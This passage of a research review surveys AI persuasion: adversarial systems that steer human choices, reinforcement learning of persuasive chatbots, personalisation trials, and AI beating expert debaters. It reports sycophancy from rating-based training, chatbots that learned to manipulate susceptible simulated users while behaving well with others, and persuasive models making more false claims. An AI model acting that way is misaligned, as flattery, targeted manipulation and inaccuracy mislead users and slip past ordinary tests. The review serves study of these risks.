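| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

Prediction therefore helps a sender even against a perfect reasoner, but the table also shows how a sender can persuade without it. If judges are split evenly between the two thresholds and the prosecutor can't tell which one a judge has, he can design for 0.6 and get convictions in 50% of cases. Knowing each judge's threshold would raise that to 55%. The benefit grows as people differ more. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the best single design gets convictions in 37.5% of cases, and knowing each judge's threshold raises that to about 56%.

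*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) proves that a sender who knows a person's preferences to within a tiny margin nearly always does almost as well as one who knows them exactly. The exceptions involve people who are nearly indifferent between options. In one example, a job candidate chooses her referees, and the recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one. If he thinks the two contracts are equally good for a qualified candidate and chooses the one she prefers, her expected payoff is 0.5. If he very slightly prefers the short contract, he never offers the long one, and her payoff falls below 0.1.

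*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) examines a person who can only accept or reject a proposal, and finds that a sender who knows nothing about her preferences has no reliably good strategy. It also finds that if the sender knows only which circumstances would make the proposal more attractive to her, and not by how much, he can keep his loss to at most 1/e, or about 0.37 on a scale where certain success is worth 1.

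A sender can also learn about people from what they do. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a person who has other sources of information that the sender can't see. The sender tries different ways of releasing information, infers from the person's choices what the other sources are likely to reveal, and then settles on one approach. The guaranteed limit on the sender's average loss per round halves only each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, so the method suits a platform that deals with people every day far better than a campaign that texts them once. It also works only while the other sources stay the same.

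Real people don't update their beliefs as neatly as the judge. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several mathematical models of how people depart from the ideal. In one, a person moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one that the evidence supports. If the judge moves 80% of the way, a result that should raise her belief in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it only to 0.46, and she acquits. A prosecutor who knows this can aim for a result that should raise her belief to 0.55, and get convictions in about 55% of cases. In this case, the judge's bias protects her a little, even from a prosecutor who has predicted it.

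### A system trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine could learn to steer people from a model of how they choose. Learning by trial and error on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people playing simple games normally. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to influence that network, rewarding it whenever the network made the choices they wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

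Networks of this kind can learn habits that simpler models rule out. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had people choose repeatedly between two buttons that sometimes delivered a snack. Healthy participants were less likely to press the same button again just after it had delivered one, whereas in standard learning models a reward makes the same choice more likely. The network reproduced this pattern and predicted people's next choices better than those models.

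In the first of the 2020 study's three games, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and won a cent whenever their choice carried a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, but could choose when to do so. If timing had made no difference, players would have had no reason to favour either side. The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the side it was promoting 70% of the time.

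The adversary steered players toward the promoted side mostly by controlling what they found out. It put rewards on that side when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. If a player tended to return to the promoted side after one unsuccessful try elsewhere, the adversary placed a reward on the other side just after the player had left. The imitation network tracked the player's choices during each game so that the adversary could adjust to them.

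The second game required people to press a key when they saw one common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It had no information about the individual player, so it relied on predicting how people in general would respond. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip up, while spreading them out enough that players did not become alert to them.

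In the third, players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The researchers also trained a version to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and that worked too, so the method can be used for or against a player's interests.

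None of these games involved an argument that a player could inspect and reject. They show that a system can steer behaviour by controlling what people experience, which is closer to manipulation than to persuasion as defined here. They also show why a model that predicts ordinary behaviour well may be less reliable when used to persuade people. In the first game, the adversary got 76.4% against its imitation of people but 70% against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may have differed. More generally, they warn that steering pushes people into situations missing from the data on their free choices, where the model's predictions can be wrong.

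### The choice engineering competition

The game with the two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The competition was meant to test whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants had to distribute 25 rewards to each side over 100 choices to draw players towards one side. They could fix the schedule in advance or submit a program that adapted it to each player.

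In simulations before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein showed that steering choices depends heavily on having the right model of the chooser. Their artificial player kept a running estimate of the reward from each side and usually picked the side with the higher estimate. A fixed reward schedule optimised for that kind of player drew 64% of its choices to the target side. A rule of thumb that put the target's rewards first and the other side's last drew 55%, and a schedule optimised for a different model of choice drew only 53%. Schedules that adapted to the individual drew 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one, so adapting helped only if the model was correct.

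The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, an adaptive program based on the intuition that people like regularity for its own sake. At first, every second click on the target side paid a cent, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped and resumed only when the player came back. On average, players chose the target side 69.8% of the time, more than under any other entry and about the same as with the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained.

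*Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's own account, attributes the idea to colleagues who tested early versions and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team's best fixed schedule had reached about 64%, about the same as the winner of the contest for fixed schedules. The adaptive program scored about six points higher, but it also used a different psychological idea, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reacting to individuals.

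The steering cost people money. Players under the winning program earned no more than they would have by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. The other side paid just as well, but players who stuck with the pattern stopped checking it, so what they had seen supported the false conclusion that it paid less.

The effect was large, but the conditions were about as favourable to the designer as they could be. Players had a cent at stake each time and no reason to be suspicious, and the program controlled everything they knew about the two options. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) that estimated their average effect to be close to zero after correcting for unpublished failures. The competition shows that a designer can strongly influence choices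 with one good idea about people in general, but it gives no reason to expect shifts this large in a shop or an election, where people have other sources of information.

### Practising on simulated people

Developers can train a language model to persuade in much the same way as Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary. One model plays the persuader and another plays the person being persuaded. The two hold many conversations, which are scored by how far the simulated person's view moved. Training then makes the persuader more likely to give the kinds of replies that led to high scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and developers need human participants only to test whether it worked.

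Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built such a setting from Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, replacing the prosecutor and the judge with two language models discussing contested claims from online debates. Training considerably improved a small persuader, and the improvement carried over to simulated persuadees built on other models. To check that the persuadee was realistic, they asked 45 people to judge 149 conversations, and these people generally found the direction and size of its changes in view reasonable. Their judgments suggest that the persuadee's reactions weren't obviously absurd, but people can find a reaction plausible in someone else's conversation without reacting that way themselves.

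A single score at the end of a conversation reveals little about which reply made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore measured the simulated persuadee after every turn, for instance by how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" when asked if it was becoming more open to the proposal. Each persuadee had a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure, which the persuader had to discover in conversation. After training, a small model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best untrained model did so in 25.8%, and training on final outcomes alone gave 35.8%. Outright refusals were uncommon for every model, so the models differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision.

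Prediction can also be part of how a persuasive AI is trained. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained an AI fundraiser that re-estimates the donor's personality after each exchange and uses the estimate to choose among 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility. The personality estimates raised its scores, but the donors in the training conversations were simulated, and other models estimated how much they would give.

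All of this work is weakened by its use of simulated people in place of real ones. Liu and colleagues complain that most simulated persuadees are either too compliant or stubborn for no reason. In a sample conversation from Zeng and colleagues, the simulated donor calls the chance to give a fantastic opportunity. When asked how much it would like to give, it suggests two dollars and explains how many children that would feed, which is what a fundraiser would be expected to say. A persuader that practises on such partners may learn what works on language models playing a role rather than what works on people.

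Researchers have tried to fix the problem by building psychology into the simulation. In the scenarios by Liu and colleagues, a persuadee becomes permanently resistant to a strategy if the persuader repeats it more than twice without progress. The idea that repetition breeds resistance comes from psychological research, but Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two themselves, and a persuader can learn their rule without learning anything about people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues instead varied how the simulated persuadees reason. They turned criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into contests between a prosecution and a court, and gave the courts different rules for updating their beliefs. Small models trained against this mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against ideal reasoners.

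That test used GPT-5-mini as the court. Testing on a model that played no part in the training can reveal whether a persuader has only learned one simulator's quirks, but not whether it exploits errors that language models share. Digital twins, for instance, were consistently more rational than the people they simulated. A gain measured on simulated persuadees suggests that the training works on some targets, but only trials with people can show how much of the gain carries over to them.

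### Influence that nobody intended

The systems described so far were explicitly designed to move people towards a choice that somebody had picked in advance. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people on a video or shopping site, is usually rewarded instead for engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched. Engagement depends on people's tastes, which depend partly on what they have seen before. The system can therefore increase engagement by finding items that suit a person's tastes or by changing those tastes.

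Suppose a viewer watches ten minutes of nature films a day and would keep doing so as long as the site offered them. If the site shows her angry political clips instead, she watches only eight minutes a day for the first 20 days, but then she acquires a taste for them and watches 20 minutes a day. Over 100 days, she would watch 1,000 minutes of nature films or 1,760 minutes of clips (20 × 8 + 80 × 20). A system rewarded for today's viewing would choose the films, while one rewarded for the total would learn to choose the clips, even if nobody had decided to make her angrier about politics. It only has to find, from the records of many viewers, that this sequence of videos leads to more viewing, which requires no concept of anger or taste.

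A system designed to maximize only the next click can still shift people's tastes, though planning further ahead makes the problem worse. If a viewer is slightly more likely to click on one kind of video, the system shows her more of it. She gets used to it, clicks on it more often, and sees less of everything else. Her click history then seems to confirm that she never liked the alternatives, much as the players in the competition concluded that the other side didn't pay.

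The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can also benefit from making its users more predictable, because people with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. In that case, the influence comes first and improves the prediction.

Training chatbots on users' approval creates a similar pressure. People tend to give good ratings to correct and helpful answers, but also to answers that flatter or agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A chatbot that keeps agreeing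 with someone can make that person more confident in a mistaken view, even though no one intended to promote it.

Outsiders struggle to detect such effects because they see neither the reward nor what the person would have liked otherwise. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit for systems that control rewards. They imitate human choices with a network of four units, small enough for researchers to trace how a given schedule of rewards steers it.

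Unintended influence can even become tailored to particular users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. In some simulations, only 2% of users responded well to manipulative answers. The chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. An ordinary test could easily miss this, since 98 out of 100 users would get unobjectionable answers. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

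## Whether knowing the person makes a message more persuasive

A sender can tailor a message to someone's demographics (such as age and political party), to a profile of their personality or values, or to what they have just said in the conversation. Several of the best-known figures on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive do not come from comparing the same model with and without information about the person.

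### GPT-4 with personal data

The most cited evidence for a large effect is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

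People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without that access. If half of those who debated a human ended above some point on the agreement scale, their odds of doing so were one to one. Odds 81.2% higher are 1.812 to one, or a 64.4% chance. The paper also reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when it and the human opponent were not equally persuasive. That figure is the same odds ratio in another form, not a count of debates GPT-4 won.

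That comparison changes two things, replacing a human with a model and adding the data. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than the human baseline, and humans with the data had odds 15.7% lower, but chance could explain either difference. GPT-4's own odds were 48.7% higher with the data than without it (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487). The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and that it was not significant. The plausible range runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. Each of the two GPT-4 conditions had only 150 debates.

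Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments were much the same in features such as length, tone and analytical language, whether or not the model had personal data about the person it was trying to persuade.

### Messages matched to a personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies, with 1,788 people in total, of messages tailored to personality and values. OpenAI's models wrote the messages, which advertised phones, sneakers and holidays or encouraged exercise and climate action. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant. Tailoring worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness to experience, but not at all for agreeableness.

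In most of these studies, participants rated messages written for different kinds of people, and the researchers checked whether extraverts, for instance, preferred the advertisement written for extraverts. Such a preference does not show that a tailored advertisement works better than an ordinary one. An extravert may prefer the lively phone advertisement to the quiet one because the quiet one puts her off, and she may like a standard advertisement as much as the lively one.

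Only the last study included a generic version. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each person based on their most unusual trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers for the two versions, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, tailoring made no significant difference. Matz and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a city break has more to tailor, since an advertisement can promote ruins to one reader and nightlife to another.

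Nobody in these studies bought anything, and matching had a weaker effect on how much people said they would spend than on their ratings. In a study where each person saw only one phone advertisement, people rated the matched version as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more for the phone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings. Groups of 440 and 804 people saw ten real Facebook political advertisements and rated an advertisement as slightly more persuasive when its wording suited their own level of openness.

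### Trials that measured changes of opinion

When researchers measure opinions instead of ratings, the advantage of tailoring mostly shrinks or disappears. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a 200-word political message for each participant on the spot, using one to nine facts the person had supplied. Other participants got a message tailored to the wrong facts, or the best message GPT-4 could write without any personal facts. The table shows the shift in opinion, in percentage points, relative to a control group.

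| Issue | Tailored to the right facts | Tailored to the wrong facts | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the difference between the correctly tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the untailored message did significantly better. On NATO, tailoring to the right facts beat tailoring to the wrong ones by more than four points, but the untailored message beat both, so comparing only the two tailored messages would have made tailoring look effective. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

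*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two American experiments with nearly 3,700 people, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. All of GPT-4's approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a message tailored to the participant was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points but could easily have missed one of half a point.

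In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested messages in advance and used machine learning to pick the ones that worked best on particular kinds of people, rather than asking a language model to guess what would appeal to someone. This method comes closer to forecasting uplift, and it gave an advantage, though the size varied a good deal between the two main policies they studied. Targeting on several attributes worked no better than targeting on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", while Hackenburg and Margetts cite the same study as evidence that it can work on some issues.

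The most precise estimate comes from the large British study that Simon describes, which had 76,977 participants across three experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tried three ways of using personal information in conversations:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
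- They trained models on past conversations along with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model on the same information to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade this person most, and sent that one.

The last method is close to the one in the argument from prediction, because the system forecasts a person's response and acts on the forecast. Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment. By comparison, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic prompt.

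### Reacting to what the person says

In the British study's untailored condition, the model could still read participants' replies. If someone objected to a policy's cost, the model could address that objection without knowing anything else about her. The 0.43 points therefore measure what background information adds to a conversation and exclude any persuasiveness the model gains by adapting to replies.

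That gain can be at most about three points, the gap between the study's conversations and its fixed messages, or roughly a third of a conversation's effect. Answering each person's own objections may explain some of the gap, but the conversations also lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for six-turn conversations over a single message, whether GPT-4 argued its case directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change. A better test would compare a conversation with a fixed text of the same length and with as many factual claims.

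Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 American election. Each participant described a specific claim, and an AI challenged it either with information or with arguments that appealed to the participant's values. Both kinds of conversation reduced confidence in the claim, with no significant difference between them.

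Both conversations were tailored to the claim the participant had made, so this result doesn't show that tailoring failed. It suggests that once a model is answering what someone believes, appealing to their values does about as well as giving them facts. The comparison groups either had a control conversation or read a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Neither group was given a good untailored argument, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from answering the participant's particular belief.

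### Why the results differ

Salvi and colleagues found a large gain from personal data, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one. Both studies used conversations, so the difference between messages and conversations does not explain the gap, but chance could. If answers on the British study's 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points is less than 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 3% higher odds. The corrected range from Salvi and colleagues, from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, includes that figure, so the two results are compatible, though the British one is far more precise. Pooling the published studies does not yet help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) includes 12 comparisons between models and people, but only one used personal data, and it came from Salvi and colleagues.

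The results on personality differ partly because ratings are easier to change than opinions or behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. People may also enjoy an advertisement that seems to be about them and still not buy the product.

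Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, had a different objection to Hackenburg and Margetts's work. They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and that "simple sociodemographics" gave it too little to work with compared with psychological profiles. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point. They answered the second by saying that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information but rarely have personality scores. They also agreed that effective tailoring might need richer data than many people had expected.

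The objection has some merit, because models tend to write for a stereotype. Hackenburg and Margetts note that training a model on human feedback may push it towards the most common view in a group, so that a message for a young Democrat ignores how much young Democrats differ. The Columbia mega-study offers similar evidence, since its digital twins performed weakly and demographics alone accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. This helped isolate the effect of presentation but left most of what a persuader could tailor untested.

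However, limited data about people cannot fully explain why personalization adds so little. In the British study, the models had people's own written reasons for their views, which are more relevant to changing those views than a personality score, but the gain was still under a point.

The remaining explanation is that people mostly respond to the same things, so tailoring adds little. If one argument for sanctions on China works best for nearly everybody, tailoring could even make a message less persuasive, because the model might drop that argument for a weaker one that seems to suit the reader. This would fit the China result, where the untailored message moved people by nearly 12 points and the tailored one by about seven, although stereotyped writing could also have produced that gap.

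Knowing a reader's profile is not enough to make a message persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 people texts on ten divisive issues. The texts that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's profile changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The study included no untailored texts from GPT-4, so we cannot tell from it whether the tailoring helped.

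### Chatbots with long memories

After a year of daily use, a personal assistant may have a record of someone's worries, habits, quarrels and changes of mind. None of these trials gave a model that kind of information. A chatbot with such a record is closer to what people fear than one given a stranger's age and political party.

*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that uses what it knows about a persona to persuade it. The system stores a conversation history spanning several years and keeps four kinds of record for each persona: what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the persona currently is, which strategies have worked, and how the persona makes concessions. It draws on these records before each reply. Its targets are personas rather than real people, so trials would be needed to show whether the method works on real people.

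The evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that more data would help much. Extra facts added little in studies by Tappin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts, and 500 answers improved the Columbia twins only modestly. But those data mostly described what a person is like. A record of which arguments someone accepted and which annoyed them is closer to evidence of uplift, especially if the persuader varied its approach at random over many conversations.

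A convincing trial would use people's real chat histories, with their consent, and randomize whether the model had access to them while it argued. It would also need to be large, because a trial with 150 people in each group could miss even a gain several times the size of the British one.

### The share that depends on prediction

In the British study, untailored conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points. Adding personal information raised that to about 8.9, so the information accounted for roughly 5% of the total. If it added one point, the maximum, it would account for about a tenth. Reacting to what people said could account for up to a third, but only if it explained the whole gap between conversations and fixed messages. That is unlikely, because the models also said much more in conversations.

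These figures come from paid British participants discussing policies. Tailoring may matter more for purchases like the trip to Rome, where people want different things from the same product. For political persuasion by current chatbots, though, most of the effect does not depend on predicting the individual. Banning political chatbots from using personal data would protect privacy, but on these figures it would reduce a shift of nearly nine points by less than half a point.

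## How conversational AI out-persuades people

Experiments up to mid-2025 gave little evidence that AI persuades better than people. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily explain. About a year later, AI was clearly out-persuading world championship debaters.

The two results are compatible, because they come from different models in different settings. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of their 12 comparisons, participants read one fixed text instead of having a conversation. A model's speed gives it no advantage there, because readers can't tell how long a text took to write. When the researchers analysed model, topic and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to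 people's was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in fixed texts. They advise caution, because an analysis with several factors and only 12 data points can easily fit noise.

One of the seven studies, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. But a campaign can script and edit a video, whereas a person in a live chat has to think of each reply on the spot.

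Another of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), compared AI with human persuaders in live chats and did find an advantage for AI. Some participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, and others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from people overall.

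The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary members of the public, who wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Showing that a model is superhuman at persuasion requires testing it against much better persuaders than these.

### Size, training and instructions

The large British study that tested personal information also measured how much a model's size, training and instructions each added to its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues.

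The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. To isolate the effect of size, they gave open models of different sizes the same further training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.8 more percentage points of persuasion. Among commercial models, which companies train further in their own undisclosed ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

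The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies worked better, adding 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. This method also made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group without much money or hardware could build an effective persuader. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing between them made less difference.

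Even when the system knows nothing about the participant's background, the second model reads the conversation so far and predicts which draft will be most persuasive. It may pick replies that suit this participant or replies that would persuade almost anyone, and the overall gain in persuasion doesn't show which.

The instructions given to the AI mattered about as much as the extra training. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, about 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction. They included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversations about personal experience.

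### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Models told to use facts made many more checkable claims. The number of these claims in a conversation, true or false, is its claim density. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

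More of the claims were also wrong. Across the study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, the same change in instructions lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%. Choosing the most persuasive draft lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 points less accurate.

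False claims might persuade better than true ones, or a model that makes more claims might run out of accurate ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to make things up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims. The test was weak because the rise was so small.

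The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The combination would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

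No human persuaders took part in this study. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might persuade better than even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce so much information so quickly during a conversation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Several of the same researchers then compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants exchanged messages with either a person or a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The persuader argued for one of ten British policies, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

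The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world championship debaters. They also included professional canvassers and the winners of a four-round online tournament that the researchers held to find talented amateurs. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. Each debater had about five practice conversations before the contest, and the experts competed for £1,000 bonuses.

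| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI's effect was nearly twice as large. Using only the best human persuaders would not have narrowed the gap much. The researchers estimate that persuaders of the same type differed from one another by less than a point in most cases, and none outperformed the AI.

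Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Coaching narrowed the gap, but debaters who had used the tool still trailed the AI by about four points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length closed the gap. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was 4.2 points less persuasive and tied with the coached debaters. It still had all its knowledge and fluency, so a leading model was about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert when both wrote at a similar length and speed.

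Some of the AI's advantage in speed came from the study's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text, and they also prevented people from typing while waiting for an answer. A professional persuader would probably keep a file of prepared replies, which would save typing, but would still have to find the right reply and adapt it to what the other person had just said.

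### Whether the number of claims explains it

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could fit more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell most when it was slowed down, each by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about seven points.

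The researchers then sorted the conversations into 13 groups by type of persuader and compared each group's average number of claims with its average change in opinion. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average opinion change between groups (R² = 0.89). The figure was almost the same for the human groups alone and for the AI groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

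The R-squared of 0.89 comes from only 13 points on a graph, each an average over hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals, so 0.89 does not mean that claims explain 89% of why people changed their minds. Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, the figure from the 2025 study, losing 25 claims should have made the slowed AI 7.5 points less persuasive, but the drop was 4.2 points. A gain of about 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubles fits those two versions of the AI better.

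A correlation like this cannot show that the claims persuaded people, because slowing the AI down reduced both the number of words and the number of claims. A shorter reply also has less room to answer an objection or explain why a fact matters, and the number of claims may partly reflect how much of this the AI did. When the researchers included both words and claims in one analysis, claims were more closely related to persuasion, but nobody had varied the two independently.

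Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to a direct test by changing what the AI could say. Their 2,193 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI argued against it. With its usual instructions, the AI reduced people's confidence in the theory by 10.9 points. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning relied on stories and appeals to empathy instead, and reduced confidence by only 3.8 points. Facts and arguments therefore produced most of the effect, at least for beliefs that the facts contradict.

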